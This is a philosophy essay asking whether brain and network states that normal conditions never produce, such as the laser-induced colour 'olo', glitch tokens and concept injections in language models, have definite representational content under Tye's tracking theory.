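The human retina has three types of cone cell, called L, M and S because they respond most to long, medium and short wavelengths of light. The M cones' range of wavelengths overlaps completely with those of the other two types, so any light that stimulates an M cone also stimulates nearby L cones, S cones or both.

In *Novel color via stimulation of individual photoreceptors at population scale*, Fong, Doyle and colleagues (2025) got around this overlap by controlling where light landed on the retina. They mapped 1,000 to 2,000 cones in each participant's eye and identified the type of each one. During the experiment, they filmed this patch of retina in infrared light so that a computer could follow the eye's constant small movements. A laser swept across the patch, and the computer switched it on only over the M cones, delivering about 100,000 tiny pulses a second. The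 participant looked at a fixed point and saw a small coloured square off to one side.

The researchers estimate that only a third of the light captured by cones stayed in the intended cone. In their model, the rest spreads evenly over the surrounding cones. For a participant whose cones were 32% M, an M cone would therefore have received about two and a half times as much light as an L cone.

Five people, including three of the study's authors, made 222 colour matches. The laser's colour and an adjustable colour appeared in turn in the same place, and the participant turned dials until the two looked the same. In one version, the adjustable colour was light of nearly a single wavelength, which is as saturated as ordinary light can be. A more saturated colour seems to contain less white. Every participant had to add white to the laser's colour to match it to this light, at wavelengths between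 501 and 512 nanometres, which look teal. The laser's colour without added white was therefore more saturated than the purest teal light.

The researchers call this colour "olo". Participants described it with words such as "teal", "green" and "blue-greenish". They consistently rated its saturation as 4 out of 4, compared with an average of 2.9 for single-wavelength light of the same hue.

In a control condition, the researchers aimed each pulse two cones away from its target, and the square took on the laser's ordinary colour. Participants could also tell which way a red line was tilted on an olo background, but could only guess when the pulses missed. Three of them knew the purpose of the study, but expecting to see olo wouldn't have helped them identify the tilt.

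Some vision scientists deny that olo is a new colour. According to Smithsonian Magazine, John Barbur told the *Guardian* that it is only "a more saturated green". John Mollon, in Gonville & Caius College's *Explaining the discovery of a 'new' colour* (2025), agrees that the hue isn't new. He explains that the retina sends the brain information about the ratios between the cones' responses, and the laser pushes these ratios beyond their normal range. Staring at the complementary colour and then looking at blue-green light might do the same, though only an experiment could show whether the result matches olo.

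These critics don't dispute that olo is more saturated than ordinary colours. If character is content, that difference in saturation must be a difference in what the experience represents, whether or not olo counts as a new colour. The criticism makes the problem more specific, because it suggests that only the saturation is unfamiliar.

### What Tye's definition implies

Tye (2000), quoted in Pautz's *Sensory Awareness Is not a Wide Physical Relation* (2006), says that optimal conditions involve "no peculiarities in the outside setting". A laser that follows individual cones is a peculiarity, so the olo state (the brain state behind the experience of olo) never occurs in optimal conditions.

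By itself, the "if and only if" clause of Tye's definition would give this state far too many contents. In optimal conditions, the state is always absent, so it covaries perfectly with every other thing that is always absent, such as a cone-targeting laser or a round square. The "because" clause excludes all of these, since a state that doesn't occur has no cause. Read strictly, then, the definition implies that the olo state represents no colour. (A shade of dye that nobody has yet made poses no such problem, because a visual state could track it if someone used the dye on a cloth in daylight.)

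It would be ad hoc to call the laboratory the optimal setting for the olo state only because it produces that one odd experience. Macpherson considers a similar claim about a different unusual colour, supported by a comparison with microscopes. People need a microscope to see some features of a surface, and we don't think the microscope distorts those features. But Macpherson points out that microscopes meet a general requirement of vision, that an image on the retina must be large enough. If the laboratory were the optimal setting, the olo state would also represent a pattern of laser pulses, which is not what the square looks like.

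The same equipment can produce an ordinary illusion. One of the lasers normally looks green, but when the researchers aimed it mostly at L cones, participants saw red or orange. As with the white plate under a red lamp, the cause is unusual but the state is familiar. The state still represents what it does in daylight, so the experience is mistaken. The olo state has no such content from daylight. Olo is therefore a problem because the state is unfamiliar, not because the input is unusual. The same distinction applies to artificial networks.

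There are four main ways to respond:

- The olo state represents no colour, so the square doesn't look any colour to the participant.
- What the state represents is indeterminate, and so is how olo looks.
- The state gets its content by extrapolation from similar states that do track colours.
- Olo has a definite look that doesn't come from tracking.

### No colour, or no definite colour

If the olo state represented no colour, the participants would be wrong to think that the square looked teal. A defender of this view could say that the brain state produces their reports without any experience of colour. But the participants have normal eyes and ordinary histories, so the only reason to doubt their reports is the theory.

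This response also implies that a participant adding white to olo would suddenly start to see a colour once the mixture came within the range of ordinary light. Participants made this kind of adjustment repeatedly, and Fong and colleagues report no such change.

It is more plausible that the state has indeterminate content, but the results show little sign of this. Participants used different names for olo, but people also disagree about what to call ordinary teal. The matching wavelengths were within 11 nanometres of one another. The matches did vary more for colours further outside the ordinary range, which Fong and colleagues attribute to the matching method. It becomes less precise when a participant has to add light to the colour being tested.

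Even if reports varied, that wouldn't show that the experience is indeterminate. *It's not easy seeing green* describes earlier experiments in which flashes the size of a single cone looked very different in hue from one flash to the next. The experimenters couldn't choose which type of cone to stimulate, so different flashes may have caused different but definite experiences.

If the olo state represents only a general property, such as being bluish green, and no exact shade, that would explain why olo looks like a kind of teal, but not why it looks more saturated than dull teal or pure teal light, which are also bluish green. Macpherson's *Novel Colour Experiences and Their Implications* (2021) describes a similar proposal by Alex Byrne and David Hilbert, that colour-blind people see less specific colours than other people do.

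### Extrapolating from similar states

Colours vary in hue, saturation and brightness. Suppose that a separate feature of the brain's visual state tracks each of these, and let a be the activity that tracks saturation. We can measure the saturation, s, of a mixture of m units of pure teal light and n units of white light as

$$s = 100 \times \frac{m}{m+n}$$

Pure teal light has a saturation s of 100, white light has 0, and an equal mixture of the two has 50. Suppose that in optimal conditions a is always half of s, so that a ranges from 0 to 50 and s = 2a. If the laser raises a to 60, this rule gives s = 120, so the olo state represents a teal with a saturation of 120.

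Colour matching can give a number of the same kind. Suppose a participant adds 2 units of white to 10 units of olo, and the result matches 12 units of pure teal light. Then

$$10\,\text{olo} = 12\,\text{teal} - 2\,\text{white}$$

Here m is 12 and n is −2, so the saturation is again 120. The minus sign means the participant had to add white to olo rather than to the teal light.

Nothing can have a saturation of 120 on this scale, because that would require a negative amount of white light. The experience of olo is therefore inaccurate, but its content is definite. This explains why olo looks teal, why it looks more saturated than pure teal light, and why adding white gradually makes it look ordinary.

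A reading can be definite even if the value it indicates is impossible. For example, someone could push a thermometer's needle down to −300 °C, which is below absolute zero. But people decided what the marks on a thermometer mean, and a tracking theorist has to explain how a brain state gets its content without such a decision.

Dretske's example of a clock suggests one explanation. If someone writes "12" on a clock face that has no other numbers, every other position of the hands implicitly gets the function of indicating a time. Similarly, if evolution gave ordinary colour states their functions, unusual states might get functions by belonging to the same system.

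Macpherson reports an objection from William Seager, who describes a speedometer designed for speeds between 20 and 40 miles per hour. Its needle jumps about erratically below 20, except that it points to one particular spot whenever the speed is exactly 10. Seager says that the needle doesn't have the function of indicating 10 miles per hour, because the match is an accident. He thinks that to show that a state has an implicit function, one should be able to explain what evolutionary advantage the function gave.

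The olo state seems more like the needle moving smoothly past 40. None of our ancestors benefited from seeing olo, but a system in which more activity always means more saturation is useful because the rest of the brain can apply one rule to all its states. The olo state could get its content from that rule.

### What extrapolation assumes

Extrapolation assumes that the parts of a visual state have contents that combine in a regular way. Tye's definition gives content to each state as a whole, without reference to other states. Berger calls such theories atomistic, because they allow for a creature that experiences only one colour. Such a creature would have no other colour states to extrapolate from. To use extrapolation, Tye would need a new definition under which features of states track quantities such as saturation.

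Tye has already begun to divide colours into parts. As Pautz explains, Tye proposes four properties (reddishness, greenishness, yellowishness and bluishness) and identifies each with a complicated property of how surfaces reflect light. An orange thing is both reddish and yellowish. Olo would presumably be greenish and bluish, but ordinary teal is too, so Tye would still need to explain why olo is more saturated.

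The simple colour space also assumes that hue stays the same when saturation changes, but adding white to a coloured light can change its hue (the Abney effect). Fong and colleagues acknowledge that the wavelength that matches diluted olo may therefore not have exactly the hue of undiluted olo. A more realistic rule would have to let the dimensions affect one another.

A harder question is why the rule should continue in a straight line. The rule s = 2a fits every case in optimal conditions, but so does a rule on which s equals 2a until s reaches 100, then stays at 100 as a increases. On the second rule, olo has the same saturation as pure teal light, so the two should look equally saturated. Participants did see a difference, but rejecting the second rule for that reason would use how olo looks to work out what the olo state represents, and Tye's theory is supposed to explain how things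 look by what states represent.

Tracking alone gives no reason to prefer either rule, because the two differ only about states that never occur in optimal conditions. The best reason to prefer the straight line is probably that the brain treats the olo state as a stronger version of a familiar state, for instance by passing on a stronger signal. But then content depends on how brain states relate to one another as well as on what they track.

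Berger defends a theory that already allows this. On Berger's theory, each perceptual state has a place among a creature's perceptual states, and it represents the property with the corresponding place among the properties the creature can distinguish. No property of ordinary lights and surfaces has a place corresponding to the olo state. Participants could distinguish olo from ordinary colours, so we could add it to the colour space. But a pattern of laser light on the retina would then occupy that place, and we would have to explain why the experience seems to present a vivid teal square instead.

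### Afterimages and reddish green

People reported colours outside the normal range long before the laser experiment. Macpherson describes several such colours that involve afterimages. If you stare at one colour and then look at a white or grey surface, you usually see an afterimage of roughly the complementary colour. If the surface is already that colour, the afterimage may make it look more saturated.

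Paul Churchland says that after staring at blue-green, he can look at a highly saturated orange surface and see an orange more vivid than any object could be. Mark Johnston describes a supersaturated red that people can see after about twenty minutes of bright green light in an otherwise dark room. Churchland also reports that projecting a blue afterimage onto black produces a colour as dark as black but still blue.

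The evidence for these colours is weaker than the evidence for olo. The usual explanation of them predicts that green leaves a red afterimage, but the afterimage is magenta. Riccardo Manzotti concludes that supersaturated red is a myth, because people are really seeing magenta against red. Macpherson replies that one could get a red afterimage by staring at cyan and then project it onto a red surface, which Manzotti's argument doesn't rule out. She thinks more experiments are needed.

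If Mollon is right that a similar method could produce olo, the olo state might sometimes occur outside the laboratory, for example when someone looks from a field of red flowers to a teal pool. This wouldn't give the state a content under Tye's definition. The pool would cause the state only in someone who had just been looking at red, so the state wouldn't track the pool's colour.

In *Environmental representationalists on Afterimages and Phosphenes*, Schroer includes afterimages in the first and perhaps most important group of objections to theories like Tye's. (Phosphenes are the blobs of colour people see when they press on their eyes.) Macpherson explains that, for Tye, an experience of a red afterimage represents redness even though nothing red is there. This account works for ordinary red, because the same kind of state tracks red things in good conditions, but it fails for supersaturated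 red, which no state tracks in any conditions.

Tye also suggests in a footnote that afterimages might be unreal objects that people are aware of, but Macpherson notes that this isn't part of Tye's official account. According to *Johnston on hallucination and direct realism*, Johnston uses supersaturated red as an example of a property that hallucination makes available to people. A tracking theorist who agreed would still have to explain how a brain state could represent a property that nothing has ever had.

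Reddish green is harder to explain by extrapolation. In 1983, Hewitt Crane and Thomas Piantanida used an eye-tracker to keep the border between a red and a green stripe at a fixed place on the retina. The border faded, and some observers said the area turned both reddish and greenish. In a later version that made the red and green equally bright for each person, six of seven observers reported such colours. But when other researchers tried a similar experiment without an eye-tracker, participants matched the colour to an ordinary brown.

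If people did see reddish green, they saw an unfamiliar combination of hues, not an extreme degree of a familiar one. Tye might say that their experiences represented something as both reddish and greenish. Byrne and Hilbert make a similar proposal, on which a surface is either reddish or not, and Macpherson objects that observers saw some parts of the area as redder and others as greener. Allowing degrees of reddishness would answer this objection, but Tye would still have to explain how a state could represent a combination that has never caused it.

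### A definite look that doesn't come from tracking

Internalists hold that what an experience is like depends on what happens inside the subject, so the olo state can have a definite character even though it doesn't track anything. Pautz describes a simple model with two channels in the brain, one for red and green and the other for yellow and blue. In the first channel, activity above the resting rate means red and activity below it means green. In the second, activity above the resting rate means yellow and activity below it means blue. If the first channel is at +0.6 and the second at −0.4, the model predicts an experience that is 60% reddish and 40% bluish. For olo, both channels would presumably be below their resting rates, and the response would be more extreme than ordinary light could cause.

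The model is too simple to prove internalism. Pautz acknowledges that it doesn't exactly match the activity of the relevant cells researchers have found. An internalist who uses it to predict how olo looks is also extrapolating, since the evidence for the model comes mostly from ordinary colours.

But an internalist uses extrapolation to predict the character that the olo state already has. A wrong rule would make the prediction wrong without changing how olo looks. For a tracking theorist, the rule determines what the olo state represents and therefore how olo looks, so there has to be a fact about which rule is correct.

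Pautz still thinks that experiences represent colours. He holds that processes in the brain help determine which colours they represent, and that nothing outside the mind has any of these colours. On this view, olo needs no special treatment, because tomatoes aren't red either. The drawback is that Pautz takes representation to be a basic relation with no physical explanation, whereas Tye's definition was meant to provide one.

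A tracking theorist who wants to keep a physical explanation can still use extrapolation. But if the brain's treatment of the olo state makes the straight-line rule correct, then two people whose states track the same colours in daylight could see different colours under the laser because their brains differ. The theorist would have to accept this part of the internalist view.

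## Network states that training never produced

The laser that produced olo put people's brains into an unfamiliar state. Researchers can also put a network into an unfamiliar state, but most strange inputs don't do this. The red billiard ball, for example, may put the ripeness checker into its familiar ripe-tomato state. If that state represents ripe tomatoes, the checker misrepresents the ball. If the checker also had experiences, the ball would look to it just as a ripe tomato does. The experience would have a definite character, even though training included no billiard balls.

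Many of the most alarming failures are probably of this kind. When an altered photograph of a dog puts a classifier into its usual "cat" state, we can ask what that state represents, but the state is not new. An answer, whether strange or ordinary, doesn't show whether the network's state is new. One classifier might answer "cat" through activations that photographs of cats regularly produced in training, and another through activations that no training photograph produced. To tell these cases apart, we would have to compare the activations with those from training.

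Language models offer clearer examples of unfamiliar states. Some occur when a model processes tokens that almost never appeared in its training text, and others when researchers add numbers directly to its activations.

### Tokens that training hardly touched

Developers choose a language model's vocabulary of tokens before they train it, often using a different collection of text. The model's calculation begins with each token's embedding. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, explain what happens to a token that never occurs in training. In models with separate embeddings for input and output, a training step changes a token's input embedding only if the token is in the text at that step. The exception is weight decay, which shrinks weights slightly at every step. If η is the size of the step and λ the strength of the decay, the only change to the embedding e of an absent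 token is

$$e \leftarrow (1 - \eta\lambda)\, e$$

If weight decay shrinks the embedding by one part in 100,000 at each step, less than 1% of its original length remains after 500,000 steps. Without weight decay, the embedding keeps its random starting value. In both cases, its values are unrelated to how people use the token.

Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, found that some tokens make language models respond strangely. While sorting token embeddings into clusters, they noticed that the tokens nearest the cluster centres were often odd strings such as " SolidGoldMagikarp". When they asked ChatGPT to repeat this string, it answered "distribute", and it repeated " TheNitromeFan" as "182". A version of GPT-3 responded to other tokens with insults, with "I can't hear you" or with "You are a banana". Rumbelow and Watkins suggested that the vocabulary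 came from web text full of usernames, game logs and code from online shops, and that the developers then left much of this text out of the training data.

Land and Bartolo later found a way to detect these tokens automatically. In models with separate input embeddings, they looked for tokens with unusually short embeddings, then checked whether the model could repeat them. Typically, between 0.1% and 1% of a model's vocabulary failed this check. *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1* (Willison, 2025) describes a token, " Nameeee", that the DeepSeek models took for an emoji or a mathematical expression. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) lists GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5 among the models with such tokens.

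Tang and colleagues also provide evidence that the text itself is not the problem. They replaced each troublesome token with ordinary tokens that spell the same text. Across ten models, this repaired 85.1% of the tokens on average without changing any weights. For example, "fortawesome" had led one model to describe a game about building forts, but after the replacement the model correctly described a library of icons. However, the researchers counted a token as troublesome even if a model only misspelled it or miscounted its letters, so some of the tokens may have been common in training.

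If the string " SolidGoldMagikarp" never occurred in training, whether its embedding has any content depends on which of the three candidates sets the optimal conditions. The training distribution gives the embedding no content, since nothing caused it there. The embedding occurs when and because the string is in the text, and people can type the string in ordinary use. It therefore tracks the string in the intended deployment setting and in idealized conditions.

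But the embedding is an unlikely basis for an experience. Tye requires an experience to be poised to affect beliefs, and these models couldn't repeat the string. The later activations matter more. *Addressing Tokenization Inconsistency in Steganography and Watermarking Based on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that an earlier project found that such tokens also cause unusual activity in a model's middle layers. If the calculation ends in the usual state for the word "distribute", that state has its usual content and misrepresents the text. The activity in the middle layers is harder to interpret. Untrained embeddings tend to be alike, so the activity may differ little from one odd token to another. When Rumbelow and Watkins asked a model for one of these tokens, it sometimes produced a different one.

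Extrapolation gave the olo state a plausible content because familiar states track saturation, and olo is an extreme degree of it. But many of the odd tokens have embeddings near the centre of the embedding cloud. A point there is roughly the average of thousands of word embeddings, and there is no average of "tomato", "Tuesday" and "although" for it to represent.

Indeterminate content seems the best of the four responses here. Rumbelow and Watkins sometimes got different answers to the same prompt, even with the model set to choose its most probable token every time. They guess that several tokens had almost equal probabilities, so tiny rounding errors changed which one ranked highest. One would expect near-ties if training had never fixed the state's function, though varied answers don't prove that its content is indeterminate.

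### Concepts that researchers inject

Researchers can also produce an unfamiliar state without any unusual text. They take the activations h at some layer and add a vector v, which is a list of numbers of the same length, multiplied by a strength α:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) used this method to test whether Anthropic's Claude models notice an injected concept. To make a vector for "dust", Lindsey recorded the activations just before a model answered "Tell me about dust", then subtracted the average for other words. In the main test, Lindsey told the model that a researcher might inject a thought and asked whether it detected one.

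At the best layer and injection strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the injected concept in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials with nothing injected, it never reported an injected thought. Lindsey points out that injection never occurred during the models' training, and that a vector may represent something different in the model from the word used to produce it.

Suppose v has length 1, and the amount of activation in its direction is between 3 and 5 in texts about dust and close to 0 in other texts. If a researcher adds 4v during a conversation about something else, the amount is within the usual range for texts about dust, but its combination with the other activations is new. Similarly, participants saw red when researchers aimed a green laser mostly at their L cones. If each part of the model's state has its own content, the state mistakenly represents dust. Tye's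 definition assigns content to whole states, so it would need the same revision that extrapolation required for olo.

The best reason to think the injected part keeps its content is that the rest of the network processes it as usual. In *Did I See It or Think It?*, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into models that process both pictures and text. When they added a visual vector for pizza to the activations that carry the image, Gemma-3-27B described pizzas in a photograph of a zebra. In ordinary captioning, injected objects appeared in up to 87% of captions for photographs that didn't contain them. If Gemma had visual experiences in the zebra case, it would be hard to deny that they represented pizzas.

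The same researchers also asked Gemma to list what it saw separately from any injected thought. With a plain grey image and a vector 10% as long as the original activations, it never listed the injected concept as something it saw. At 20% it did so in 22.7% of trials, and at 40% in 51%. On Tye's account, a thought about a pizza and a visual experience of one may both represent a pizza, but only the experience has the poised, nonconceptual content that phenomenal character requires. The strength of the injection might therefore affect whether there is an experience of a pizza at all, as well as what it is like. Gemma's answers are weak evidence of such a change because they also depended on the wording of the prompt.

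When an injection is too strong, the model stops working properly, which Lindsey calls "brain damage". An injection of "dust" led Claude to mention a faint speck of dust as if it were really there, and an injection of "vegetables" led it to say that fruits and vegetables were good for it. Still stronger injections often produced garbled text. In our example, adding 40 would give an amount eight times the largest that any text about dust produces. A straight-line rule implies that this state represents something extraordinarily dusty, but nothing in the network supports that rule if the later layers no longer use the amount to measure anything to do with dust. Olo is different because participants could still compare it with familiar colours and dilute it until it matched one of them.

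Lindsey also injected random vectors, which don't come from any concept. Claude detected these in only 9 of 100 trials, even at a high strength, and the words it produced showed no pattern. A random vector is a good candidate for a state without content. It may contain small amounts of many familiar directions, but there is no more reason to treat one of them as its content than another.

### What a model's reports can tell us

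Participants' reports were the main reason to think that olo had a definite look. Claude's descriptions of injected thoughts may be weaker evidence of what those states represent, because a model can detect an injection without having access to its content. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested two large open models, Qwen and Llama, with 821 concepts. Depending on the layer, Qwen detected between 3.6% and 53.9% of injections but named the right concept in only 1.3% to 13.9% of trials. When it named a wrong concept, the answer was "apple" 74.8% of the time, so a model's answer can be poor evidence of what the injected state represented.

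Some claims of detection may not reflect detection either. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) warns that in small models an injection may make "yes" a more likely answer to any question. Lederman and Mahowald found little sign of this bias in the large models they tested. At one setting, however, Qwen claimed in 29% of trials to feel as though it had hands. It claimed to detect injected thoughts more often, so the bias explains only part of the result.

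*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces how Gemma detects injections. Features in the layers just after the injection respond to additions in many directions, and they suppress later features that would otherwise produce the answer "no". Naming the concept depends largely on other parts of the network. Since training included no injections, the training distribution can't make the state behind "yes" represent an injection. Lindsey suggests that the mechanism may compare activations with what would be expected in the context. The state might then represent that something doesn't fit, as when a text suddenly changes subject.

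An internalist could still hold that an unfamiliar network state has a definite character that doesn't come from tracking. But no network's report supports this claim in the way that the participants' reports supported it for olo. Tracking theorists are therefore freer to say that such a state has no content or indeterminate content.

### Whether a state keeps its role

Extrapolation assumes that part of a network does the same job with unfamiliar data as with familiar data. An early reason to doubt this assumption came from BERT, a language model from 2018. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in its last layer. Among questions from the website Quora, neuron 221 responded most strongly to those about the meanings of songs. Among passages from Wikipedia, it responded most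 strongly to sentences that began with dates and described historical events. Among sentences from novels, it responded most strongly to those about people taking out or handing over objects. Across four collections of text, the neurons they examined had an average of 2.5 different patterns each.

If the optimal conditions include all four collections, high activity in neuron 221 doesn't track songs, dates or objects, because each of those patterns held within only one collection. Random combinations of neurons showed patterns about as often as single neurons did, partly because BERT gives similar activations to similar sentences. For any direction, the most active sentences from one region are therefore likely to resemble one another. Bolukbasi and colleagues did find some directions along which particular words became steadily more or less frequent in more than one collection. Only directions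 of this general kind give much support for extrapolation.

More recently, researchers have studied whether a language model marks statements as true or false in the same way when the wording is unfamiliar. They train a probe to separate true from false statements using the model's activations. The usual score, AUC, is the probability that the probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance level, and 0 means the probe ranks every false statement above every true one.

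Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, altered statements by adding typos, changing the word order, negating them or translating them into French or Spanish. They measured unfamiliarity by perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the model's average loss per token. A model that gives every token a probability of 1/20 has a perplexity of 20. In one Llama model, probes that used activations to separate true statements from false ones scored at least 0.96 on simple statements in their original wording, but the scores fell as perplexity rose. The researchers trained and tested the probes on the same kind of altered text, so the decline shows that true and false are harder to distinguish in the activations themselves when the wording is unfamiliar, not only that old probes fail on new data.

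Other results are more encouraging. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that more capable models represent truth more consistently when statements are negated, and that probes often work well on new tasks. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) finds both general and specialized directions for truth. Probes trained in one domain worked in most others but failed on some kinds of lying, such as telling people what they want to hear. Training probes on all the domains together restored good performance. However, *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) still describes transfer between datasets as difficult.

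*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes trained on simple positive statements were almost perfect on such statements from an early layer. On negated statements, however, probes from layers 4 to 10 scored about 0. This may be because these layers register whether two things go together, such as Paris and France. That would separate "Paris is in France" from "Paris is in Japan", but it would give the wrong result for the same sentences with "not" added. Probes from the middle layers handled both kinds of statement.

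A researcher who had only the positive statements could have extended the early probe's rule to negated ones and been wrong every time. A good fit to familiar cases therefore doesn't justify extrapolation. For a network, we also need evidence that later layers use the state in the unfamiliar case as they do in familiar ones. Researchers can test this by changing the activation slightly and checking whether the output changes in the usual way. Moderate injections of "pizza" seem to pass this test, while untrained tokens and injections that produce garbled text fail it. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* finds that specialized directions have more effect on a model's output than general ones, so a state's content in one domain may not carry over to another.

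### Where a training distribution ends

All this assumes that we can distinguish familiar states from unfamiliar ones. A common claim about machine learning casts doubt on that, because it implies that in high dimensions almost every new input lies outside the range of the training data. The range here is the set of all weighted averages of the training inputs.

A simple model shows why this could be true. Suppose that each input is a list of *d* independent numbers, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Take a new input *x* and measure how far each input extends in the direction of *x*. The new input itself extends about √*d*. Among *N* training inputs, the one that extends furthest in that direction reaches only about √(2 ln *N*). A blend can't extend further than all the inputs that went into it, so *x* is almost certainly outside the range if

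$$\sqrt{d} > \sqrt{2 \ln N}$$

With 100 numbers per input and a million training inputs, the new input extends about 10 and the furthest training input about 5. For a training input to extend as far as the new one, there would have to be more than *e*⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹, of them. The numbers in a photograph are not independent, but photographs probably vary in enough ways for the claim to hold for many of them too.

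An input outside the range of the training inputs can still be on-distribution. In the simple model, most training inputs would also lie outside the range of the others. Tomorrow's photograph of a tomato from the same camera and conveyor belt may lie outside the range of today's, but it is still the kind of photograph that the engineers used in training. An even blend of a photograph of a tomato and one of a truck is inside the range, although no training photograph looked like it. The untrained tokens near the centre of the cloud of embeddings also show that a state can be surrounded by familiar states without being familiar. A network can also respond to an input outside the range with a familiar type of state.

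A better measure of familiarity is how often something similar occurred in training, but this has no clear boundary either. Land and Bartolo's measures of undertraining varied with how often a token occurred, across ten orders of magnitude. Perplexity also varies continuously. Rumbelow and Watkins found 374 problematic tokens in a vocabulary of 50,257 and judged about 133 of them "truly weird" and 241 "merely confused". ChatGPT repeated one of the confused tokens, "ysics", as "physics".

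Suppose the token for a rare fruit occurs ten times in training. Its embedding might move towards those of other foods without yet distinguishing the fruit from a vegetable. After ten thousand occurrences, the model might treat the token as the name of one particular fruit. On a tracking theory that takes account of how the network uses its states, the embedding's content would become more determinate during training. If the model had experiences whose character depended on this content, that character would become more determinate too.

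Rarity doesn't always make a state's content less determinate. A new sentence can consist of common words in a common order, and the model may combine them by rules it has used millions of times. Determinacy comes in degrees because training can establish a state's role more or less firmly, and how often a state occurs is only one influence on that.

### Degrees of content and the sharpness of consciousness

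Tye can accept that some experiences have a less determinate character than others, such as a feeling halfway between pain and pleasure. Similarly, a model could have an experience that was indeterminate between representing a fruit and representing a vegetable.

The difficulty arises at the boundary between states with content and states without it, as it did for a Swampman whose states acquire content gradually. Tye needs a sharp line between representing something and representing nothing, but there seems to be no exact number of occurrences of a token, such as 412, at which its state first represents something. Tye explains how consciousness can be sharp when a condition about the global workspace is vague by comparing it to a nightclub that admits only good-looking people. Someone who is borderline good-looking doesn't get in, so everyone is either inside or outside. It might help to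 hold, likewise, that a state is conscious only if it definitely represents something, but it is just as hard to find an exact number of occurrences at which the state first *definitely* represents something.

Tye has an easier reply for a single undertrained token. The token usually appears among ordinary words, and the states those words cause have their usual contents, so the experience as a whole would definitely represent something even if one part were indeterminate. Tye also allows experiences with very little content, such as hearing silence, which he takes to represent the absence of sound.

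This reply doesn't work for a strong injection, which can overwhelm all the activations at once. Lederman and Mahowald found that coherent answers became less common as injection strength increased. Suppose the model was conscious to begin with, and the content of its whole state also fades gradually to nothing. Tye must then say that its consciousness stops at an exact strength, though the model's answers give no sign of one. A philosopher who accepts borderline cases of consciousness, as Papineau does, can instead say that the experience fades out along with its content.
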